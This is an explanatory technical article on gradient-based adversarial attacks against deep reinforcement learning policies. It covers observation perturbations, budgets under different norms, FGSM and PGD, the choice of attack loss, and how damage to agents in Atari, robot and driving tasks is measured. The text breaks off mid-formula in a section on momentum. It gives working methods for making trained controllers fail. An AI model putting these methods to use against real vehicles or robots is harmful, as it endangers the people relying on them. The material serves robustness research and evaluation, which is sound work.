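# Gradient attacks on deep reinforcement learning policies and the loss functions they use

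## What an attacker of a policy can change, and how success is measured

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns a task by acting and collecting rewards. Deep reinforcement learning builds the agent around a neural network, and these agents have learned to play Atari games from the screen image, walk in simulation and steer cars. A small, deliberately computed change to the input can completely change their output, a weakness researchers first found in image classifiers. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) showed that such changes sharply lower the scores of trained Atari agents. Later attacks differ in how they compute the change and in the quantity they try to increase.

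### The agent and its outputs

At each time step the environment (a game of Pong, say) is in some state s. The agent receives an observation of that state and chooses an action a. The environment then gives a reward, a number that may be zero or negative, and moves to a new state. This repeats until the episode ends, for instance when one player wins. In the Atari experiments of Huang and colleagues, an observation is the last four screen images in grey, each 84 by 84 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, for a total of 28,224 numbers. An observation may not show the whole state, since a camera image leaves out whatever is behind a truck, but papers on these attacks often assume that the observation reveals the state and write s for both.

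The return is the total reward of an episode. Training algorithms usually discount it by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ a little below 1. For example, with γ = 0.9, rewards of 1, 0 and 2 give a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62, compared with 3 without discounting. The policy, π, is the function that turns an observation into an action or a probability distribution over actions. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected future reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The state value V(s) is the expected future reward from following the policy from state s onwards, including the first action. A critic is a network that estimates Q or V. The victim is the trained agent under attack, whose weights no longer change.

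Five training algorithms recur in the literature, and their networks put out different things.

- DQN (deep Q-network) outputs one Q-value per action. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced this design, in which one pass through the network yields the Q-values of all actions. In a game with six actions the network returns six numbers, and the agent takes the action with the largest.
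- A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) outputs a probability for each action and, in the usual design of *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an estimate of V(s) from a second output of the same network.
- TRPO (trust region policy optimization) outputs a probability distribution over actions, and the agent draws from it.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization) also outputs a distribution. For continuous actions such as the torques on a robot's joints this is typically a Gaussian, and in the version that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, analyse, the network computes its mean while the spread stays the same in every state.
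- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) outputs the action itself, a vector of numbers with no probabilities attached, and trains a separate critic alongside.

An attacker of a DQN can see which action has the lowest estimated value. The probabilities from a TRPO policy don't show this, since of two actions with a probability of 1% each, one may be harmless and the other fatal. A DDPG policy outputs no probabilities, so an attacker can't lower the probability of the best action and has to measure distances between output vectors or use the critic.

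### The observation attack

The attacker sits between the environment and the victim. At time step t, the attacker reads the observation of the true state s_t, computes a perturbation δ_t, and passes s_t + δ_t to the victim. The victim picks its action from this perturbed observation, a_t = π(s_t + δ_t), but the environment carries out a_t from the true state s_t. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that plans its route from a GPS reading. Changing the reading does not move the car, but a route planned from the wrong position can lead it into a wall.

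The attacker changes what the victim observes, but not the ball in Pong, the rules or the victim's weights. Other attacks alter the environment's behaviour or the victim's actions before they reach the environment. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) treats those as a separate family. It also points out that, because the true state is unchanged, a perturbation at step t affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the victim's decision at step t. Even a large change in the network's outputs has no effect if the action stays the same.

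According to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), attackers are usually assumed to have direct access to the observation channel or to be able to infer it. A white-box attacker also knows the policy's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute the gradient of any differentiable function of the policy's output with respect to the observation. This uses the same backpropagation as training, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the observation.

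A black-box attacker cannot see the victim's weights, but can train a substitute network on the same task and use its gradients to craft attacks that may also fool the victim. Huang and colleagues tested one attacker who knows everything about the victim's training except the random starting weights, and another who does not know the training algorithm either. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, restricted the attacker further, to 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour per victim and a copy of the task to practise in. The attack aimed to make robot and driving controllers violate their safety limits. Across five simulated tasks with three budgets each, it did more harm than every other attack with the same access in 12 of the 15 cases, and in 7 of those 12 it also did more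 harm than attacks that had access to the victim's own critics.

"White-box" attacks assume different amounts of access. Fan and colleagues list, for each attack, whether it needs the victim's gradients and whether it also needs the victim's critics. An attacker may have access to the policy but not the critic, because a deployed controller needs its policy to run, while the critic of a PPO or DDPG agent is not needed after training. Zhang and colleagues object to critic-based attacks partly because the critic from training is often impractical to use.

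### The budget

Without a limit on δ the attacker could replace the observation altogether. The budget ε sets the limit, and the norm determines what it is a limit on. For δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0):

- the maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest single change, 0.4;
- the Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of squares, 0.5;
- the sum norm, ‖δ‖₁, adds up the absolute changes, 0.7.

A limit on the maximum norm of a perturbation lets the attacker change every pixel slightly, while a limit on the sum norm lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels. To compare them, Huang and colleagues scaled each limit to the size of a perturbation that changes all d inputs by ε. This gives ε for the maximum norm, ε√d for the Euclidean norm and εd for the sum norm. With d = 28,224 and ε = 0.001, the three limits are 0.001, 0.168 and about 28.2. The sum-norm limit is enough to turn 28 pixel values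 from black to white, whereas the maximum-norm limit lets no value change by more than 0.001.

Huang and colleagues note that a frame perturbed by 0.001 is indistinguishable from the original after conversion to an ordinary 8-bit image, and no human would see the change. The perturbation exists only in the array of decimal numbers that the network reads, so an attacker who could alter only the stored 8-bit image could not introduce it.

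Budgets also do not carry over from one task to another. Fan and colleagues apply theirs to the raw sensor values, before the victim does any rescaling, and use 0.05 to 0.20 on most of their robot tasks but 0.003 to 0.007 in the driving simulator. Which range is weaker depends on what the sensors measure.

### One problem, three choices

With these pieces the attacker's problem at a single time step fits on one line:

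maximise L(s + δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

L is the attack loss, the quantity whose gradient the attacker follows. For images there is a further constraint, which Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, write out explicitly: every pixel of s + δ has to stay between 0 and 1. (Some attacks turn the problem round and look for the smallest δ that changes the decision.)

The line does not specify the budget, the attack loss or the optimiser, which is the procedure that searches for δ. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2021) makes the same division for image classifiers and shows that each choice can make a network look safer than it is. The budget may exclude changes that a real attacker would use, and the optimiser may miss the maximum of the loss. Less obviously, the loss may be highest at a change that is not the most harmful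 one.

Whether an attack loss is a good one depends on how the victim turns its outputs into actions. Suppose a victim gives three actions the probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and the attacker maximises −ln of the probability of the first action. One perturbation changes the probabilities to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, with a loss of 0.92. Another changes them to 0.45, 0.55 and 0.00, with a loss of 0.80. A perfect optimiser would choose the first perturbation because its loss is higher, but if the victim always takes the most probable action, only the second changes what it does. Xia and colleagues found this pattern in failed attacks on a real classifier, where the loss rose and the probability spread over several classes, but the predicted class stayed the same. If the victim instead samples its action from the probabilities, the first perturbation is more effective, since it leads to a different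 action 60% of the time, compared with 55% for the second.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Huang and colleagues took from image classification, specifies the optimiser, a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient, but not the loss L. Projected gradient descent (PGD) also leaves L unspecified, but it takes many small steps and returns to the allowed set after each one. An attack described as "different from FGSM" may therefore take more steps, use another loss, or do both, and its name often doesn't make clear which. In *RoAd-RL*, the software library of Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), the loss belongs to the policy object and the optimiser to the attack object. FGSM and PGD there try to increase the same loss, so comparing them isolates the effect of the extra steps.

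Published comparisons of attacks seldom change only one thing at a time. Mohan and colleagues describe a 2017 attack by Pattanaik and colleagues as an adaptation of PGD to reinforcement learning, but Zhang and colleagues credit the same work with both "multi-step gradient descent and better engineered loss functions". Either change could explain a stronger result. Attacks with the same kind of loss can also differ in the number of steps. The survey by Schott and colleagues lists the attack that maximises the difference between the victim's clean and perturbed outputs as requiring one gradient computation, whereas Fan and colleagues run a version of it for 100 steps.

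The field uses "multi-step" in two senses that are easy to confuse. In the phrase from Zhang and colleagues, the steps are gradient steps, which repeatedly update one perturbation while the game state stays fixed. In the survey by Schott and colleagues, "multi-step planning" refers to time steps, and describes an attacker who accepts a small gain now for a larger one later in the episode. The attack by Fan and colleagues is multi-step only in the first sense. It takes 25 gradient steps at every time step, or 7,500 over an episode of 300 time steps, but it looks only one time step ahead and restarts its search at each new observation.

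### Where a policy differs from a classifier

An attack on a classifier raises the loss against the true label. A frame of Pong has no true label, since nobody has recorded the correct move. Huang and colleagues instead use the action that the victim policy weights most highly on the clean observation. This assumes that the policy plays well. If it plays badly, the attack may steer the policy away from a mistake.

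Wrong actions also differ in how much they reduce the victim's expected return, whereas the success criterion for a classifier usually counts every wrong label the same. Suppose three actions in a state have Q-values of 5.0, 4.9 and −10. A perturbation that moves the victim from the first action to the second counts as a success but lowers the Q-value of the chosen action by only 0.1, while one that moves it to the third lowers it by 15. A loss that only drives down the probability of the first action does not distinguish between these two outcomes.

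A policy's action helps determine its next observation, so errors build on one another, whereas a classifier processes each image independently. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. In open ground, where many neighbouring positions lead to much the same future, an agent can lose nearly all the information in its observation and still recover. On the bridge, the same corruption makes crossing virtually impossible. The gradient of a loss defined on the current output does not reflect these later consequences unless the attacker supplies a value estimate or plans ahead, as in the theory that Zhang and colleagues develop for the strongest possible adversary.

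### Measuring the damage

The common measure of attacks on classifiers is the attack success rate, which *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) defines as the share of inputs that the model gets wrong under a perturbation within ε. The nearest equivalent for a policy would be the share of time steps at which the action changes. As the bridge and the Q-values above show, this share can be high when the attack does little harm and low when the harm is total.

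Researchers run whole episodes under attack and report the policy's return. Huang and colleagues average the undiscounted return over ten episodes. The result is meaningful only when compared with the return without an attack and, as in the experiments of Fan and colleagues, the return under random noise within the same budget. The comparison with random noise separates the effect of the gradient from that of a noisy sensor. Readers also need to know the task's range of scores. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21, so an agent that falls from 21 to 0 has lost 100% of its return but is only halfway to the lowest possible score.

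A single ε is also a weak basis for comparison because, as Cinà, Pintor and colleagues warn, an attack may do well at one budget and poorly at another. For classifiers, the remedy is to plot a curve over many budgets. RoAd-RL does something similar for policies by computing the area under the curve of performance against ε. It also computes the mean and median return, the drop from the clean return, and the return in the worst few per cent of episodes. This last measure matters if the victim is a vehicle, because a good average return does not rule out an occasional crash.

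A total count of safety violations can understate the strength of an attack that ends the episode early. Fan and colleagues, who count violations instead of reward, therefore report the total along with the rate per time step and how often episodes end early. For example, a car that commits 20 violations in 200 steps has a rate of 0.1. If a stronger attack causes 10 violations in 20 steps and then a crash, the total halves but the rate rises to 0.5.

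## The fast gradient sign method applied to a policy

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced FGSM as a fast way to fool image classifiers, using one forward pass through the network, one backward pass to get the gradient, and one step. Three groups applied it to reinforcement learning in 2017. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, perturbed a DQN's observations while it was still learning Pong, to teach it a policy of the attacker's choosing. Huang and colleagues attacked agents that had finished training, as did Kos and Song (2017) in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*. The survey by Schott and colleagues credits Behzadan and Munir with the earliest demonstration on a DQN. Huang and colleagues claim only to be the first to attack trained agents.

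### From gradient to step

Let g be the gradient of the attack loss with respect to the observation. It has one slope for each of the d inputs. For a small perturbation the loss is close to its straight-line approximation:

L(s + δ) ≈ L(s) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

Under a maximum-norm budget, each δᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever the others do. The attacker can therefore maximise each term separately. The largest possible value of gᵢδᵢ is ε|gᵢ|, which the attacker gets by choosing δᵢ = ε where the slope is positive and δᵢ = −ε where it is negative. Put together, this is FGSM:

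δ = ε · sign(g), with a predicted rise in the loss of ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|)

If the slopes are 0.3, −0.001 and 2 and the budget is 0.01, the step is (0.01, −0.01, 0.01) and the predicted rise in the loss is 0.023. The second input moves as far as the third, although its slope is 2,000 times smaller, because the budget applies to each input separately.

The predicted rise grows with the number of inputs, while the largest single change stays at ε. This is central to Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of why such attacks work. For an Atari observation of 28,224 numbers, a budget of 0.001 and an average slope of 0.1 give a rise of about 2.8. If the attacker chose each sign at random, most of the contributions would cancel. The rise would average zero, and for equally steep slopes its typical size would be about 0.017, which is smaller by a factor of 168, the square root of 28,224. In *Robustness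 of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved more generally that where the boundary between two classes is flat or nearly flat, random noise has to be about √d times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the class, where d is the number of inputs.

For a linear function, the sign step is optimal. Goodfellow and colleagues applied FGSM with ε = 0.25 to a logistic regression that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Deep networks are not linear, but FGSM is usually justified, including by Huang and colleagues, on the grounds that they often consist of surprisingly large linear pieces. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on image classifiers and found that the clean image and its FGSM version lie on different pieces. The networks were also markedly less linear along the FGSM direction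 than along a random one. This is strong evidence against the linear explanation of why adversarial examples exist. It is weaker evidence against FGSM as an attack, since the loss can change slope many times between the two images and still end up much higher.

### The same step under other norms

Huang and colleagues also derived the best step for the other two norms, with the budgets scaled as described above. Under the Euclidean limit ε√d, the inputs share one budget and the best direction is that of the gradient itself:

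δ = ε√d · g / ‖g‖₂

Inputs with steeper slopes now change more than those with flatter ones. The sum-norm limit caps the total change across all inputs at εd, so the attacker does best to change the inputs with the steepest slopes. The attacker pushes the pixel with the steepest slope all the way to black or white, then the next steepest, and continues until the total change reaches the limit. In one Pong frame that Huang and colleagues show, the altered pixels formed a second ball below the real one, and the DQN agent missed the real ball.

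They found that, at equal ε, the sum-norm attack lowered the return most, partly because of how the limits are scaled. Every perturbation within the maximum-norm limit is also within the Euclidean limit, and every perturbation within the Euclidean limit is also within the sum-norm limit. A sum-norm attacker can therefore use any perturbation available to the other two, as well as others, so with a perfect search it would never do worse.

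### Replacing the missing label

For a classifier, the usual attack loss is the cross-entropy, −ln of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Huang and colleagues trust the victim to play well and put its preferred action a*, its top choice on the clean observation, in place of the correct class. This gives the untargeted loss:

L(s + δ) = −ln π(a* | s + δ)

The loss is 0.11 when the victim gives a* a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 when that probability has dropped to 0.1.

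*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) had already recommended this substitution for image classifiers, using the network's own most likely label instead of the true one. The paper reports that a classifier trained on FGSM images became more accurate on perturbed images than on clean ones, because a perturbation computed from the true label contains information about that label, which the classifier had learned to use. The substitution is a precaution with a classifier, but an attacker of a policy usually needs it because no better label is available.

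The gradient of the untargeted loss shows what it rewards. If the network computes a score z for each action and turns the scores into probabilities p with a softmax, which makes each p proportional to e^z, then

∇L = Σ pₖ (∇zₖ − ∇z_{a*}), summed over all actions k other than a*

Each alternative action influences the perturbation's direction in proportion to the probability the policy already gives it, so the runner-up tends to have the most influence. The formula does not include how much reward the victim would lose by taking each action. A different objection, from *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* (2025), is that attacks based on a single sampled or top-weighted action miss weaknesses in the rest of the policy's distribution.

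### Giving DQN a usable gradient

The untargeted loss needs probabilities, which A3C and TRPO policies supply and a DQN does not. A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose that a victim has three actions in some state, and that the attacker can change two numbers in the observation, δ₁ and δ₂. The Q-values that the network computes change at constant rates:

| Action | Q-value on the clean observation | Change per unit of δ₁ | Change per unit of δ₂ |
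|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1.8 | 2 | −2 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 6 |

The Q-values computed from the clean observation are the true ones, and they stay true under attack. The victim prefers A and still takes it after a perturbation of (0.01, −0.01) raises the computed Q-value of B from 1.80 to 1.84. Its action probabilities therefore stay at (1, 0, 0). These probabilities change only where two Q-values cross, and everywhere else their gradient is exactly zero, so FGSM cannot use it to choose a perturbation.

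Huang and colleagues put the Q-values through a softmax at temperature 1 when they compute the gradient. The victim still takes the action with the largest Q-value. *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) does the same, treating Q-values as if they were a classifier's scores.

### The attack worked through

The softmax turns the Q-values 2.0, 1.8 and 0 into probabilities of 0.512, 0.419 and 0.069. Since the Q-value of A does not respond to the perturbation, the gradient of the untargeted loss is

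∇L = 0.419 × (2, −2) + 0.069 × (4, 6) ≈ (1.12, −0.42)

B contributes −0.84 to the second number and C contributes +0.42. C has steeper slopes, but B outweighs it because B is six times as probable. The signs are (+, −), so with a budget of ε = 0.25 the FGSM step is (0.25, −0.25). After this step, the network computes 2.0 for A, 1.8 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.8 for B, and 0 + 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 for C, so the victim takes B.

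The victim has changed its decision, and any ε above 0.05 would have been enough to change it. But B's true value is 1.8, so the victim loses only 0.2 of expected return. An attacker who aimed at C could have reduced the expected return by 2.0 within the same budget.

The other norms lead to the same action. The Euclidean step is about (0.33, −0.13), which raises the computed value of B to 2.71. The sum-norm step applies its whole budget of 0.5 to δ₁, if that input can change that much, and raises the computed value of B to 2.8.

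If the victim samples its action from the softmax probabilities instead of taking the most probable one, the attack slightly increases the victim's average return. The attack changes the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.512, 0.419 and 0.069 to 0.302, 0.673 and 0.025. The loss rises from 0.67 to 1.20, as the attacker wanted, but the average true value of the sampled action also rises, from 1.78 to 1.82, because the step that makes B more likely also makes C less likely.

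### The choice of temperature

A temperature T divides the Q-values before the softmax. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) derived its effect on the cross-entropy gradient for image classifiers in training. The highest-scoring wrong class dominates the gradient at a low temperature, and the wrong classes contribute more equally as the temperature rises. The same algebra holds for an attack. At T = 2 the toy victim's probabilities are 0.44, 0.40 and 0.16, and the gradient becomes (0.72, 0.09). Its second component changed sign at a temperature of about 1.64, so the FGSM step is now (0.25, 0.25). The network then computes a Q-value of 2.5 for C, and the victim takes C and loses 2.0.

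A setting of the attack that has nothing to do with the victim therefore multiplies the damage by ten. The extra damage is luck, because the attacker reached C only because C's slopes are steep, even though C's low value reduced its weight in the gradient.

The effect of a temperature of 1 also depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but has the same effect on the softmax as dividing the temperature by 10. The DQN that Behzadan and Munir describe clips each reward to between −1 and 1 in training, which keeps its Q-values from growing too large. If the toy state's rewards were 1,000 times larger, the gap between A and B would be 200, and the softmax probability of B would be about e⁻²⁰⁰. The 32-bit numbers that networks commonly use can't represent a value that small, so the computer would round it to zero. The gradient would vanish again,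 making the victim look immune.

Image classifiers have shown this kind of false immunity. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) examined a defence called distillation, which trains the network at a high temperature and runs it at temperature 1. Training at temperature 100 raised the average size of the softmax inputs from 5.8 to 482, and attacks that used the softmax output could fail because its gradient vanished. The results of Xuan and colleagues look like another case. On a standard set of small images, their classifier trained at temperature 1 got 0% right under a 20-step PGD attack, and one trained at temperature 30 got 91% right. They interpreted this as real robustness. But an attack on the scores before the softmax, with the same budget, cut the second classifier's accuracy to 43%, so much of the 91% probably reflects a weak gradient. If an FGSM attack on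 a DQN fails, researchers should check the size of the Q-values before calling the agent robust.

### What Huang and colleagues found

Huang and colleagues attacked agents in four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) by perturbing every observation. For each game, they trained five policies with each of DQN, TRPO and A3C, using the same network design but different random initial weights. They kept up to three policies per game and algorithm, choosing from those that performed within 80% of the maximum score over the last ten training iterations. For some combinations, such as Seaquest with A3C, only one policy qualified.

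Every combination was vulnerable. In many cases, a maximum-norm budget of 0.001 cut the return by half or more. DQN policies were the most vulnerable, especially to maximum-norm attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

The ranking of the algorithms is less certain than the vulnerability itself, because each comparison uses one to three policies. Some of the gap may come from how the victims choose actions, although the experiments do not separate this from what the algorithms learned. A DQN switches completely as soon as another Q-value overtakes the largest. In the toy state, the same attack that stops a DQN from taking A leaves a sampling policy taking A 30% of the time.

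In the black-box tests, attacks were weaker when they used the gradient of another policy trained with the same algorithm instead of the victim's own gradient, and weaker still when the other policy was trained with a different algorithm. They still lowered the return substantially in most games, particularly at larger budgets. Sum-norm perturbations lost the least effectiveness, and for most games and algorithms they worked nearly as well on policies trained with a different algorithm as on the network used to compute them.

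FGSM remains in use as a baseline, and *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (2025) calls it a standard benchmark. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, ran it against four training algorithms, both on the victim's own gradient and on that of a substitute with a different network design. The average returns over ten runs for two of the four were:

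| Game | Victim | No attack | FGSM, victim's gradient | FGSM, substitute's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | DQN | 19.8 | −20.3 | 18.4 |
| Pong | PPO | 21.0 | −19.6 | 20.3 |
| Breakout | DQN | 356 | 34 | 118 |
| Breakout | PPO | 427 | 41 | 130 |
| Chopper Command | DQN | 3,556 | 401 | 2,015 |
| Chopper Command | PPO | 3,843 | 469 | 2,307 |

With access to the victim's gradient, FGSM took Pong agents from near the highest possible score to near the lowest. In Breakout and Chopper Command, all four kinds of agent kept between 8% and 13% of their return, and DQN was not noticeably more fragile than the others. Transferred attacks, which used a substitute's gradient, had almost no effect in Pong but still removed about two thirds of the return in Breakout. Huang and colleagues had transferred attacks only between networks of the same design, which may be one reason their black-box results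 look stronger. An agent that survives a transferred FGSM attack, as these Pong agents did, may still lose nearly every point to an attacker who has its weights.

### Noise and retraining

Kos and Song compared FGSM with random noise, which Huang and colleagues had not done in their experiments. Their A3C agent played Pong from a single grey frame of 42 by 42 pixels. They used the same untargeted loss as Huang and colleagues, with FGSM budgets of 0.001 and 0.005. For comparison, they added a random number between 0 and β to each pixel. Noise with β = 0.02 did little harm and noise with β = 0.05 severely reduced the agent's score, while FGSM succeeded with much smaller perturbations.

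Kos and Song describe FGSM as an order of magnitude more effective than random noise in one place and "orders of magnitude" more effective in another. Their settings support roughly one order of magnitude. The root mean square pixel change is about 12 times as large for noise with β = 0.02 as for an FGSM step of 0.001, and about 29 times as large for noise with β = 0.05. For 1,764 pixels, the square-root rule of Fawzi and colleagues gives a factor of 42. Kos and Song's noise may do more harm than that rule implies because it never darkens a pixel. With β = 0.05, it brightens the frame by 0.025 on average, and a uniform shift does not cancel out the way random positive and negative changes do.

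For engineers testing agents, random noise is a far weaker test than a computed perturbation. The Pong agent withstood noise of 0.02 but failed against a computed perturbation a twentieth of that size. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), a software tool for testing policies, treats noise as a special type of adversarial attack, which is a reasonable description since both reveal sensitivity to particular inputs.

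Kos and Song also let the trained agent continue learning while they perturbed every frame, with either noise (β of 0.05 or 0.1) or FGSM (ε of 0.001 or 0.005). They then froze its weights and attacked it with FGSM at 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. Both kinds of retraining made the agent more resilient, and FGSM retraining also protected it against perturbations larger and smaller than those it had trained on.

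The benefit of noise in the Pong experiment seems to conflict with an earlier result. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained a digit classifier on random changes of ±0.25 per pixel, and FGSM with the same budget still fooled it 86% of the time. Training on FGSM images instead reduced such a classifier's error rate to 18%. The size of the noise probably explains the difference, since it was no larger than the attack for the digit classifier but 5 to 100 times the attacker's budget in the Pong experiment.

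Kos and Song call their retraining results preliminary and warn that other attacks may still succeed. Kurakin and colleagues' work on image classifiers gives reason to take this warning seriously. After training on one-step attacks, their classifier labeled 74% of images correctly under a one-step attack at the largest budget they tested, but only 1.5% under a many-step version of that attack.

### When a new action changes nothing

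The Atari version of Pong offers six actions, but Kos and Song checked each one by hand and found only three effects: the paddle moves up, moves down or stays where it is. A perturbation can therefore change the victim's action without changing anything in the game. (Behzadan and Munir avoided the problem by using a version of Pong with just three actions.)

The untargeted loss is prone to this error because its gradient gives more weight to alternatives that are already likely. Suppose that a policy gives one "up" action a probability of 0.45, its duplicate 0.40, "down" 0.10 and "stay" 0.05. In the gradient of the loss against the first action, the duplicate has four times the weight of "down". FGSM may then use its perturbation budget to replace one way of moving up with another. An attacker who knows which actions are duplicates can sum their probabilities and use the negative log of the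 sum as the loss, here −ln 0.85, so that the loss rises only when probability shifts to "down" or "stay".

Kos and Song also mapped the A3C agent's choices around a single frame. They shifted the frame in the FGSM direction and in a random perpendicular direction, sampled the policy seven times at each point, and recorded the most common action. The map was fragmented, with small shifts leading to different actions. It stayed fragmented after they merged actions that produce the same movement, which means that many of the shifts changed how the agent moved. Retraining on noise or on FGSM made the agents more resistant to the attack but did not smooth the map, and if anything the regions became smaller.

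## From one gradient step to many

FGSM computes the slope of the attack loss once, at the clean observation, and then moves as far as the budget allows. If the loss curves, this step can overshoot the maximum. For example, suppose an observation has a single input, the budget is ε = 1, and a perturbation δ gives a loss of δ − δ². The slope at δ = 0 is 1, so FGSM jumps to δ = 1, where the loss is 0, the same as with no attack. An attacker who moves in steps of 0.25 and recomputes the slope after each one gets 1 at the start, 0.5 at δ = 0.25 and 0 at δ = 0.5, and stops there with the maximum loss of 0.25.

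### The algorithm

PGD does the same with any number of inputs. At one time step, the attacker holds the clean observation s fixed and proceeds as follows.

1. Start from a perturbation δ within the budget, either zero or random.
2. Compute the gradient g of L(s + δ) with respect to the observation.
3. Under a maximum-norm budget, add α · sign(g) to δ, where α is the step size. Under a Euclidean budget, add α · g / ‖g‖₂, so that every step has length α however steep the loss is.
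4. Project δ back into the budget. Under the maximum norm, this means cutting every change larger than ε back to ε. Under the Euclidean norm, it means multiplying δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ if its length exceeds ε.
5. Adjust δ so that every value of s + δ is valid. A pixel with brightness 0.995 can rise by only 0.005, whatever the budget.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the number of gradient steps reaches K, then show the victim s + δ.

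FGSM is the special case with K = 1, α = ε and a start at zero. (The word "descent" comes from minimising a loss. An attacker who maximises one goes uphill.)

Valid values may also have to be whole numbers. *Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026) attacked a robot planner that compares camera images with a picture of the goal. The attack took 100 ordinary gradient steps, then 20 more in whole pixel levels so the result was an 8-bit image. Changing the goal picture by at most 4 of the 255 brightness levels cut the planner's success rate from 87% to 32%, while random noise twice that size had almost no effect.

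The furthest any input can move is Kα. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) uses K = 10 and α = ε/10, which are also the defaults in the RoAd-RL library of Mohan and colleagues. If an attack with these settings starts from zero perturbation, an input reaches the edge of the budget only if all ten steps go the same way. One step in the opposite direction leaves it at 0.8ε. Bhosikar and colleagues also use steps of ε/10 but take 100 of them, so an input can change direction many times and still reach the edge.

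Large steps have a different drawback. With steps of 0.2 in the example above, δ goes from 0 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, then alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 without reaching 0.5. The attacker should therefore keep the best perturbation found, which may not be the last one.

### When one step is enough

If the loss is nearly linear within the budget, each component of its gradient keeps the same sign. Every PGD step then points the same way, and PGD ends at the point FGSM reaches in one step. Smaller budgets make this more likely.

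Ali, Al Ameedi and colleagues (2022), in *ACADIA*, ran FGSM and a 20-step PGD with the same cross-entropy loss and a budget of 8/255. Some of their victims had been through RADIAL or ATLA, two training methods meant to make agents resistant to attack. The average returns under attack were:

| Victim | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN | −21 | −21 |
| Pong, DQN with RADIAL | 20.7 | −20.9 |
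| Bank Heist, DQN | 0 | 6 |
| Bank Heist, DQN with RADIAL | 0 | 2.3 |
| Road Runner, DQN | 100 | 200 |
| Road Runner, DQN with RADIAL | 247 | 17 |
| Walker (simulated robot), PPO with ATLA | 351 | 330 |

An attack with 20 steps made the defended Pong agent lose nearly every point, although the agent looked almost perfectly robust when tested with FGSM alone. For most of the other victims, the extra steps made little difference. The Walker agent, for example, scores around 4,000 without an attack, so its scores of 351 and 330 under attack are both near-total failures.

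PGD can also do worse than FGSM. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, Mohan and colleagues divided the area under the curve of return against ε by its value without an attack. Lower scores therefore mean more damage. Their DQN agent scored 0.793 under FGSM and 0.848 under ten-step PGD. They suggest that a single step is enough to cross the boundaries between decisions, but this doesn't explain why PGD is weaker. The step size may be responsible, because FGSM always uses the full budget and PGD with α = ε/K often does not.

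The order was reversed for SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm for continuous actions, with 0.967 under FGSM and 0.590 under PGD. Mohan and colleagues attribute this to the smoothness of continuous-action policies. A loss whose gradient vanishes at the clean observation would produce a similar pattern, because FGSM would have no gradient to follow.

### Random starts and restarts

PGD climbs to a nearby peak of the loss, which may not be the highest. The three-action victim from the FGSM example shows this. For that victim, B was nearly as good as A, and C was far worse. With the same budget of 0.25, PGD from the clean observation ends at (0.25, −0.25), where FGSM also ended. Each step makes B more likely and C less likely, so B dominates the next gradient even more. At the final point, the loss is 1.20 and the victim takes B, which reduces its expected return by 0.2.

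The opposite corner, (0.25, 0.25), has a higher loss of 1.24. There the victim takes C and gives up 2.0. If the attacker starts from a random point within the budget and takes small steps, PGD reaches this corner about a third of the time. With five random starts, the chance that at least one reaches it is 86%, and the attacker keeps the result with the highest loss. The two losses differ by only 0.04, so it is largely a coincidence that the corner with the higher loss is also the more harmful one.

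A random start may lie at the far edge of the budget, 2ε from the best value. Ten steps of ε/10 cover a distance of only ε, so the attacker would need more steps or larger ones to reach it. Computing time also grows in proportion to the number of restarts.

### Momentum, averaging and noise

Attackers often add a memory of earlier gradients. With momentum, the attacker keeps a running sum,

m ← μ · m + g / ‖g‖₁

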